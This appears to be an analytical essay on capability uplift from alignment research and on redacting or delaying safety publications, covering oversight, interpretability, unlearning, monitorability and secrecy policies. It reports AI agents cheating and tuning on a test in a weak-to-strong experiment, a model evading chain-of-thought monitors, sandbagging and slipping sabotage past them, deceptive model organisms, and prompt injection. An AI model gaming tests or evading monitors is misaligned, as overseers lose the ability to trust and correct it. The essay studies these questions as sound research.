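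The system that found the study's methods may affect the pace of AI more than the methods themselves do. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Agents that can propose a training method, test it and try again on safety benchmarks could presumably do the same on mathematics or programming benchmarks, where Chen and colleagues expect progress to be easier. They warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

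## Which kinds of alignment research carry little capability uplift

RLHF may be an unrepresentative case, because companies needed something like it before they could sell chatbots, while much other alignment research meets no such commercial need. A fair comparison requires knowing how a result could make models more capable, whether anyone has used it that way, and how much more capable models became than they would have been without it. Fields such as interpretability had no standard benchmarks, so benchmark correlations can't answer these questions for them, and much of the evidence consists of case histories and informed judgement.

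### Scalable oversight

In reinforcement learning, better supervision tends to increase a model's capability. Suppose a model drafts contracts and no reviewer can spot its subtler errors. Training can't reward the model for avoiding those errors, so the model is unlikely to learn to avoid them. A method that lets reviewers catch the errors makes the contracts safer to rely on, and it also lets training reward the model for drafting better ones.

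Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal that uses this loop deliberately. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes how a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system and usually does better than they would alone. Developers then train a stronger system to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with copies of the new system. If it works, the resulting system is both aligned and very capable.

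Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so they study a substitute called weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. They measure the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(score with weak teacher − teacher's own score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's own score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and, with an adjustment to the training, got performance close to GPT-3.5's on language tasks. The paper's subtitle, "Eliciting Strong Capabilities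 With Weak Supervision", also describes how this research could lead to capability gains.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did this kind of research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both from the open Qwen family. The student had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then shared findings and code and reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

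That comparison somewhat overstates the agents' success. They could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, so in effect they tuned their methods on the test. Some also cheated. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but results on tasks the agents had not worked on are a better guide to what they discovered. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods recovered. Another method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code.

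Most of these methods rely on knowledge the strong model already has. One of them, which scored 0.78 on the original task, estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model tends to agree with it before any training. The method then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and uses the improved student to correct them again. This is a form of elicitation, and it fails when the strong model's initial answers contain no useful information.

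That seems to be what happened when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the teacher, at least when the researchers asked it only to choose between A and B. The technical report identifies the method tested as the one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The report includes no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

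The failed transfer is evidence about uplift as well as safety. The production test used judgements of which chatbot answer was more helpful, and a model that judges helpfulness better also makes a better reward model. A successful transfer would therefore have given Anthropic a cheaper way to improve a commercial product. If Anthropic finds better weak-to-strong methods, it also hopes to use them to train agents on work that is hard to grade, such as scoping a research project. That would be a large capability gain whatever the agents researched.

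People disagree about whether this is a reason to hold back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and he wants increasingly automated research to produce more insights of that sort. Ren and colleagues, who want safety researchers to avoid raising general capabilities, would leave much of this work to the companies that profit from it. But companies may not do all of it. Delaney and colleagues expect them to favour methods that produce results quickly, such as refinements of RLHF, over speculative ones such as debate. A researcher outside a company who works on debate is therefore less likely to duplicate commercial work, though if debate works well, it will presumably also make a good training signal.

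### Interpretability

Interpretability research could also improve capabilities, but less directly. Engineers improve neural networks largely by trial and error, and if they understood why a design worked, they could use that knowledge to improve it. Delaney and colleagues think the economic benefits are indirect and hard to predict but could be significant.

The best-known case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied attention heads, the components that let a Transformer (the network design behind most language models) draw on earlier parts of a text. Suppose a story introduces Marta Kowalczyk and "Marta" comes up again a page later. An attention head in one layer has already tagged each word with the word before it. An induction head in a later layer locates the word tagged "Marta", which is "Kowalczyk", and makes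 the model more likely to write that next. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

Other researchers were looking for something cheaper than attention, which compares every part of a text with every other part, so that doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. One alternative was the state space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a compressed running memory of it. Three papers took up the interpretability work in different ways:

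- In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues turned the induction pattern into a small test. Existing state space models were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. The group designed a new layer, H3, specifically to do both.
- In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli and colleagues used similar recall tasks to guide another design. They reported matching a Transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).
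- In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao used an induction task to help explain what earlier models lacked and to test their own. They also built on the H3 design.

So later researchers used the finding rather than just citing it, but they used it mainly as a test, and they had other tests. Fu, Dao and colleagues also used associative recall, a task from older work on neural memory in which a model has to look up the value that went with a key. State space models were already an active field, and the people building them would probably have noticed before long that their models couldn't copy a name from the previous page. Knowing about induction heads may have saved them some months, though nobody has measured this. The designs have also had a limited effect so far. Developers have used Mamba layers in released models, but often alongside attention, as AI21 Labs did in Jamba (2024).

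Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered such cases in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. They thought there was no general rule for when to publish, because the decision depends on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how easily someone could use it to advance capabilities. They worried most about basic findings, because a better understanding of networks readily suggests ways to improve them. They recommended that researchers publish work with low capability potential widely, and first show work with high potential to a few trusted people and organisations.

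Induction heads show how hard that sorting would be. The 2022 paper set out to explain Transformers, not to improve them. Olsson and colleagues did try a modified design, but they used it to test whether making induction heads easier to form would change when models started learning from their prompts. The paper's most useful contribution for network designers was a simple pattern they could turn into a test, and a reviewer looking for dangerous engineering details could easily have missed that pattern.

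Interpretability's contribution to safety is also in doubt. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found where a language model represents concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those representations. Templeton and colleagues said that major limitations remained. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, an October 2026 article in Understanding AI, says that the field has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. If that is right, interpretability has so far brought little capability uplift and little practical benefit, and the case for publishing it depends on future benefits.

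### Refusals and hazardous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down but doesn't make it better at the requests it accepts, so its direct uplift is usually close to zero. The same is mostly true of robustness, which includes keeping models to their instructions when someone tries to trick them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains malicious instructions meant for an AI agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

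None of that teaches Astra any mathematics. But a company that wouldn't give the older model access to its email or payments might give it to the newer one, and Delaney and colleagues see this as the main way robustness makes AI more useful. They also note that robustness can lower peak performance by making the system more cautious. Anyone who counts commercial success as uplift, as Oliver did with ChatGPT, would rate the uplift from robustness much higher. Some of this work could also help attackers, which gives researchers a separate reason to keep it private.

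Unlearning deliberately lowers a model's capability by removing hazardous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers located a model's representations of dangerous concepts and disrupted them. The model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity fell nearly to chance, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. A better way to locate knowledge inside a model might conceivably help engineers edit or add knowledge as well. Delaney and colleagues mention no such case, and they expect unlearning to make models more useful only by letting companies deploy safer models more widely.

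The main doubt about unlearning is whether it improves safety, since a capable model may be able to infer the removed information. Removing more related material makes that harder but also removes legitimate knowledge, such as biology that doctors need.

### Dangerous-capability tests and deliberately misaligned models

Tests for dangerous capabilities have more uplift potential than their purpose suggests. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators have to get the best performance they can from it. They may train it on the task or build software that lets it use the internet, and what they learn can help anyone who wants to build a better agent. Delaney and colleagues think this may have happened with METR, a non-profit that tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and operate without help. They say its work may have advanced AI's ability to act independently, but they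 don't estimate by how much.

A test can also become a training target, because engineers make faster progress when they have a clear score to improve. This is hard to avoid when the danger being tested for is that AI will speed up AI research. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's description of several such tests, from its account of a successor to GPT-6 Astra. One measures how much a model can shorten the training of a small language model. Another asks it to write code that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip. A high score on either is a warning, but AI companies also badly want it. A company could train a model on such tasks to get a better AI researcher, but the tests would then be less reliable as a warning.

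Companies already have plenty of commercial benchmarks to aim at, so publishing one more test usually adds little to capabilities. The exceptions are tests of abilities that nobody could measure before. Even then, evaluators can publish the results and keep the tasks private. Without such tests, governments and companies would have few ways to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

Researchers also deliberately build misaligned models to study problems that ordinary models don't yet show clearly. They call these model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists use. In a 2024 experiment that Delaney and colleagues cite, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. That result does little to help an engineer build a stronger system, because model organisms are usually simpler than the most advanced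 models and are built to show behaviour that customers don't want. Uplift would become a concern if researchers made a test model much better at planning so that it could scheme competently, because planning is useful for almost everything else.

As with unlearning, the serious disagreement is about what this work achieves. A model that researchers trained to deceive may respond to safety training differently from one that learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Companies may also have reasons to avoid such research, which Delaney and colleagues suggest could attract bad publicity, encourage regulation, and make a company easier to sue if it had shown in advance how its product might fail.

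### Readable reasoning

Some safety properties may require a developer to give up capability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps, or have another model read them, to look for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, quotes a policy expert who says reading the chain of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

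A model's written reasoning is informative only while the model has no incentive to disguise it. If a developer rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to misbehave without writing down its plans. Pachocki says that OpenAI has therefore tried not to supervise the reasoning during training, and that it hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to protect the reasoning from such pressure.

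OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports from the system card that when OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in a specified way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

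Yet OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment and monitorability can move in opposite directions, because what a model tries to do can improve even as it becomes harder for people to detect. But poor monitorability also makes evidence of alignment harder to trust. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the limits of monitoring.

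The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* offered an explanation for the fall, reporting that a technique that improved Astra's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn identifies the technique as recurrent depth, or looped Transformers. An ordinary Transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped one sends information through some of the layers again before it writes the token, so more of the work happens in numbers that people can't read. According to Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those figures come from other models, and OpenAI has not published how much Astra gained.

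Pachocki disputes how much the design matters. He wrote on X that OpenAI's current models, Astra included, are "within a factor of two of GPT-4" in the depth of their computation, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Pachocki gives three reasons in his essay, and the looped design is not among them:

- Models now mix reasoning with conversation and the use of tools, which developers do have to supervise.
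- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 10% of such tasks, Astra would complete about 49%. Either looping or better original training could explain the result.

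If the press accounts are right, readable reasoning has a positive alignment tax, because a developer who insisted on it would lose some of the savings from looping. Some researchers think companies should accept this loss. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts that around forty researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Several of the experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. The trend continued at OpenAI, which reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

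Research on monitoring can still have capability uplift. If a company shows its model's reasoning to the public, competitors can train their models on it, which Pachocki gives as a secondary reason for hiding it. He also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold up AI progress increasingly. If he is right, better monitoring would let companies resume or speed up training they would otherwise have held back, even if they learned nothing from it about building stronger models. Any safety method that reassured developers would have this effect, and whether the effect is harmful depends on whether the reassurance is justified.

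### How the categories compare

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in a single category. Of these, 31 were on improving human feedback (including scalable oversight), 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness, nine on safety evaluations, two on unlearning and one on model organisms. None was mainly about control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

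The two largest categories account for 50 of the 80 papers, and research in both could plausibly improve capabilities. That fits the idea that companies prefer safety research that also improves their products, but the evidence is weak. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain them. They also found no papers mainly about safe interaction between AI agents, although they expect that topic to become commercially valuable. However, companies may have kept their most useful findings private, in which case the published papers would understate this preference.

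Delaney and colleagues judged the usefulness of each category by reasoning and reading the literature. They did not measure capability uplift, and nobody seems to have measured it across all these fields. The third column of the table lists measured or documented results, and the last column gives judgements.

| Kind of research | Main route to capability | Measured or documented | Likely uplift (judgement) |
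|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Better judgements make a better training signal | 0.97 of a performance gap recovered in small models; no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Moderate, and high if it works on the largest models |
| Interpretability | Understanding a network suggests better designs | Designers of H3 and Mamba used an induction test; effect on the pace of AI unmeasured | Low so far, with a small chance of a large effect |
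| Refusals and robustness | Companies can use AI for riskier work | Astra's resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% | Very low for ability, moderate for commercial use |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Locating knowledge might help engineers edit it | Near-chance scores on dangerous topics, with little loss elsewhere | Very low |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Evaluators improve agents; tests become targets | Some tests reward speeding up AI training; uplift unmeasured | Low, but higher for new tests of autonomy or AI research |
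| Deliberately misaligned models | Few, unless researchers also improve planning | Deception generally survived safety training; uplift unmeasured | Very low |
| Readable reasoning | Competitors copy it; developers feel safe to continue | Astra controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Low, and keeping it may cost capability |

Governments face a similar comparison when they consider working with a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked how far joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that it may be suitable for rivals to cooperate on ways of verifying that the other side is keeping an AI agreement, and on shared protocols. Their criteria cover more than capability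 uplift, and some research would meet one criterion but not another. For instance, a detailed test for knowledge of biological weapons might barely advance AI but still reveal to a rival which knowledge matters most.

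## Whether removing capability details makes research safer to publish

A team that redacts a paper hopes to help people make AI safer without helping others make it more capable. That can work only if the two groups need different parts of the paper. Many organisations first decide whether to publish alignment research at all, and they have reached very different decisions.

### Secrecy by default

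MIRI's policy of secrecy dates from November 2018, when its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) explained that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen in the debate over openness about dangerous research.

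MIRI was trying to find precise ways to think about topics such as goals and agency, and it didn't know what else the answers might be useful for. It said they could resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so users know how large the error could be. This makes computing safer but not faster. Probability theory can't classify a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI would want to spread results like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but publishing results more like probability theory might do harm. It might take five or ten years to find out which kind MIRI had.

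MIRI also thought that secrecy helped its researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. A team could get the same benefit and still publish a redacted paper later, as long as it hadn't promised in advance to publish.

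MIRI also listed drawbacks, including more trouble recruiting researchers and raising money, and less useful criticism from outside. It was less worried about slowing down other researchers, because it thought its half-finished ideas were of little use to them. It compared them to Michael Faraday's journals, which most physicists could ignore once James Clerk Maxwell had turned the subject into equations.

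Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, came to think that secrecy had slowed the research considerably by removing the feedback that public work gets. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he also recalls an assumption that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", though it was unclear to him what. This is his impression, and he says some people at MIRI disagreed. MIRI (2024) has since turned to informing policymakers and the public, and it closed Demski's team. These changes are weak evidence about the effects of secrecy, because the problems were very hard and nobody can compare MIRI with a version of itself that published everything.

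Conjecture, an AI company founded to work on alignment, wrote more detailed rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and has three levels:

- Secret information goes only to named people, and each project keeps a written list of them.
- Private information goes to a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation.
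- Public information can go to anyone.

At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Everyone working on a private project has to agree before it can be made public, and so does a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture also limits access among its own staff, because secrets leak. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%.

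Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy by default has a downside, estimating that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions and are valuable only when shared. The policy therefore gives up many small benefits to prevent a few large harms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a leak would have done real damage.

### Deciding each time, or publishing by default

Anthropic has generally not published research meant to make AI systems better at tasks in general, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* also says that in 2022 it decided to use its chatbot Claude for safety research before releasing it to the public. It is less clear how the publication policy applies to alignment research that also improves capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, reports that a prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that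 the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but didn't publish everything. The post's author had the impression that Anthropic compared the benefit of each release with the commercial cost and the danger of dual use, and leaned towards publishing. Another senior researcher there said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", though writing up a result took time from other work.

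Case-by-case review can treat a method for refusing dangerous requests differently from a method for training stronger models. But reviewers have to predict how other people will use a result, and they may miss a use like the one network designers found for induction heads. Reviewers may also work for a company that gains or loses money from the decision.

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues for much more openness. It uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping important safety research private for commercial reasons. If one company discovers how to stop models from cheating on tasks and keeps the method to itself, a competitor may release a model that cheats. Other companies may spend months rediscovering the method, and researchers outside the industry have to guess which problems the companies have already solved. The post allows exceptions, which include ways to bypass a released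 model's safeguards and safety research that could advance capabilities elsewhere. It also acknowledges that duplicated work can be useful, since a second team may find a mistake in the first team's results.

Christiano makes a related argument about tests of what AI systems can do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post, he argues that developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions, and that governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He makes what he calls a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times the harm from any acceleration.

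He thinks that harm is small partly because of the overhang argument that he also used to defend RLHF. He was writing about agents built from language models, in which the model works through a task in steps that people can follow. He guessed that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, slower progress later will give back half a day. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much to safety researchers once AI is very powerful. On those figures the loss and the gain cancel, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. But he was sympathetic to anything from 0 days given back, which would make the acceleration a pure loss, to 0.9 days, which would make it clearly beneficial.

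Christiano had helped set up ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, so he had a stake in the question, though he says he supported the group because he already held these views. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents, but Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more. His argument is weaker for a new training method, because AI developers don't already know the method and may gain the most from reading about it.

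### What rivals can learn from a paper

The paper by the team that trained a model to find mistakes in computer code contains several kinds of information, and a company that wants a better programming model could use any of them.

| Layer | In the team's paper | Can the team remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| That something works | The model finds most of the faults in a set of programs | Only by hiding or blurring the main result |
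| Which direction to try | The team trained it on programs with deliberate faults | Partly, but other details may hint at it |
| The method | How the team planted faults and rewarded the model for finding them | Yes |
| The settings | The mix of data, the length of training and the size of each adjustment | Yes |
| The code, data or weights | Everything needed to run or copy the model | Yes |

The last three layers are easy to remove, but the first two may help a competitor more. Suppose a company can think of ten ways to build such a model. Only one works, and each takes two months to test. If the company tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average, or 11 months. A redacted paper that reveals the right direction cuts this to two months, and the full paper cuts it to two weeks. The full paper saves the company about 10.5 months and the redacted one saves nine, so redaction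 leaves about 86% of the harm in place.

News that an idea worked can matter even if the paper doesn't reveal which idea it was. A company that thought all ten ideas would probably fail might never have started testing them. Once it learns that someone has succeeded, the search looks like a much better investment. Because of this risk, Conjecture forbids its staff to reveal that the company uses, or even wants to use, a published technique for training networks faster. Revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

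Redacting the method and settings would remove most of the harm if everyone already knew the right direction and the hard part was the ten months of adjusting data and settings to make it work. So the value of a redaction depends on which part of the work was hard, and the team that did it often knows this best.

Small details can also reveal more than they seem to. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues on why self-driving-car companies don't share crash data. People in the industry worried that the way a company collected, stored and labelled its data would show how it used the data to train its models. Similarly, an AI team that removes its training method from a paper but publishes examples of its data could still reveal the method.

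Automated research may make missing details less of an obstacle. A company with enough computing power could give a redacted paper to AI agents like those in the experiment by Wen and colleagues and have them search for the missing method. This would work best where success is easy to measure, but the method they found might still fail on larger models, as one method from that experiment did on Claude Sonnet 4.

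### What safety researchers lose

Safety researchers also need the details that redaction removes. Without the settings, a researcher who fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether the result is wrong or they used the wrong settings. Without the code or weights, a university group may be unable to try the experiment at all. Large AI companies have more staff and computing power to fill the gaps, yet they are the readers a team worried about uplift most wants to slow down. In the worst case, redaction stops a small safety group completely while delaying a large company by a few weeks.

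Numbers that look like minor details can reveal an error or an exaggeration. Only the detailed results cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that the automated fixes for ten alignment failures left capabilities intact. If Chen and colleagues had withheld the instruction-following scores because they concerned capability, readers could not have found the problem.

Redaction also makes research harder to adopt. A company that reads that a method made a model more honest still has to learn how to use it. When a paper is useful mainly for its method, removing the method can leave little more than an advertisement for it. Other research is useful mainly for its findings. Lawmakers who want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon need the test result and some reason to trust it, but not the software that the testers wrote to get the best performance from the model. Redaction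 is therefore more promising for tests of dangerous capabilities than for new methods of alignment training.

### When redaction is worth it

Whether to publish a redacted paper depends heavily on what share of its benefit and what share of its harm remain after redaction. Suppose that publishing a paper in full would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 8, measured in the same units.

| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Net |
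|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redact, keeping 80% of the benefit and 25% of the harm | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Redact, keeping 40% of the benefit and 75% of the harm | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The good redaction removes 2 units of benefit and 6 units of harm. The bad one removes 6 units of benefit and 2 units of harm, which makes it worse than either publishing everything or publishing nothing. In general, redaction is better than full publication if it removes more harm than benefit, and it is better than publishing nothing if the remaining benefit is greater than the remaining harm.

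A redaction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it keeps 60% of the benefit in this example, it has to keep less than 50% of the harm to beat full publication, but less than 75% to beat publishing nothing. If it keeps 60% of the harm, the net is 6 − 4.8, or 1.2. That is better than publishing nothing, but the team should have published the whole paper, for a net of 2.

Redaction matters most when full publication would do more harm than good. If the harm were 14 instead of 8, publishing everything would have a net benefit of −4, and a team that couldn't redact would publish nothing. With the good redaction, the benefit would be 8 and the harm 3.5, for a net benefit of 4.5.

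One way to estimate the share of harm that remains after redaction is to measure how much time the redacted paper saves rivals. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match the result without any paper and could match it immediately with the full one. If the rival needs nine months with the redacted paper, it saves three months, and 25% of the harm remains. If it needs only three months, 75% remains. This assumes that each month saved does equal harm.

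A team could test a redaction before publishing. It could give one group of engineers the full paper, another the redacted paper and a third only the announcement, and time how long each takes to match the result. It could measure the benefit to safety research by giving both versions to safety researchers and counting how many reproduce the finding, use it, or notice an error the team planted. The engineers would have to keep the method secret, and the test could cost more than writing the paper, so it would make sense only for important results.

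Rougher evidence comes from OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. OpenAI announced them in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them, though it did say that they improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with similar results on several tests, along with an account of its training. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, so it is unclear how much it learned from the announcement. But withholding the method did not prevent a capable competitor from reaching similar results within months.

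Delaying a whole paper works differently from redacting it. If everyone would find the result within 12 months anyway, holding the paper back for six months halves the head start for both safety researchers and rivals. In the original example, the benefit would fall to 5 and the harm to 4, for a net of 1 instead of 2. Such a delay can't turn a harmful paper into a beneficial one. It helps only if the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, as it does when someone uses the time to fix a weakness the paper describes.

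### GPT-4 and two biology papers

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the model's results but withheld its size, design, hardware, training data, training method and the computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety, without saying which reason applied to which detail. The report still showed rivals how well GPT-4 performed. It also said that OpenAI had predicted some of that performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, which would encourage anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model. Google and Anthropic had models at roughly the same level about a year later, and it isn't clear whether the missing details would have got them there sooner. The omissions more clearly hurt outside readers, who could not work out which part of the training had harmed GPT-4's calibration.

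Biologists had already tried a more selective redaction. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

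No such system existed, and setting one up proved difficult because it meant deciding which scientists in which countries qualified and then stopping the details from spreading further. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the full papers after a delay. Knowing which mutations to look for might also help health agencies recognise a dangerous virus in birds. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full that year.

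Fouchier had also described his result at a conference before the board made its first recommendation, so other virologists already knew it was possible. Redaction could have protected only the details. Because there was no way to get those details to the people who watch for new viruses, redaction might have removed much of the benefit of publishing while still leaving much of the harm.

Wittmann and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2025 *Science* paper by arranging access in advance. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences of known toxins and viruses. The group, led from Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences changed but their structures probably did not. The screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the group worked privately with the software's makers on improvements, and the updated programs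 caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but researchers who want the sensitive data or code must apply to a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks who they are and how they will use it.

This is a good example of redaction, but an unusually easy one. The researchers could identify the small group of people who most needed the details, and that group could fix much of the problem before anyone else heard of it. An alignment method that also improves capabilities has no weakness to repair, and a rival that learns it a year later can still use it.

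### Tiers for AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, has proposed a similar arrangement for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information according to who should see it:

- The public would learn the research question, the general design of the study, its main results and its limitations. It would usually also learn which models the researchers tested and see an example question, perhaps with the name of a virus removed.
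- Trusted networks, including government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers, would get detailed methods and a full account of the threat. They would also learn how the testers improved the model's performance.
- Only those responsible for dealing with the risk would see specific weaknesses in a model, private test questions or the data used to train it on biology.

A finding can move between tiers depending on its content. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

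The experts disagreed about how much to reveal of the techniques testers use to bring out a model's abilities. Many wanted to publish them, but not enough agreed to put them in the public tier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on the task, or general principles such as letting the model use tools. A model can fail a test simply because the testers didn't try very hard, so some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and if it is true, there is less to hide.

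These tiers keep general results public and dangerous instructions private, which works well for biological testing but less well for capability uplift. A rival AI company can be a suitable recipient for a warning about biological weapons, because it has strong reasons to prevent an attack and little other use for the details. It would be an odd recipient for a new way to train stronger models. A team worried about uplift might need a trusted network of independent safety researchers, many of whom would lack the computing power to use the method on a leading model.

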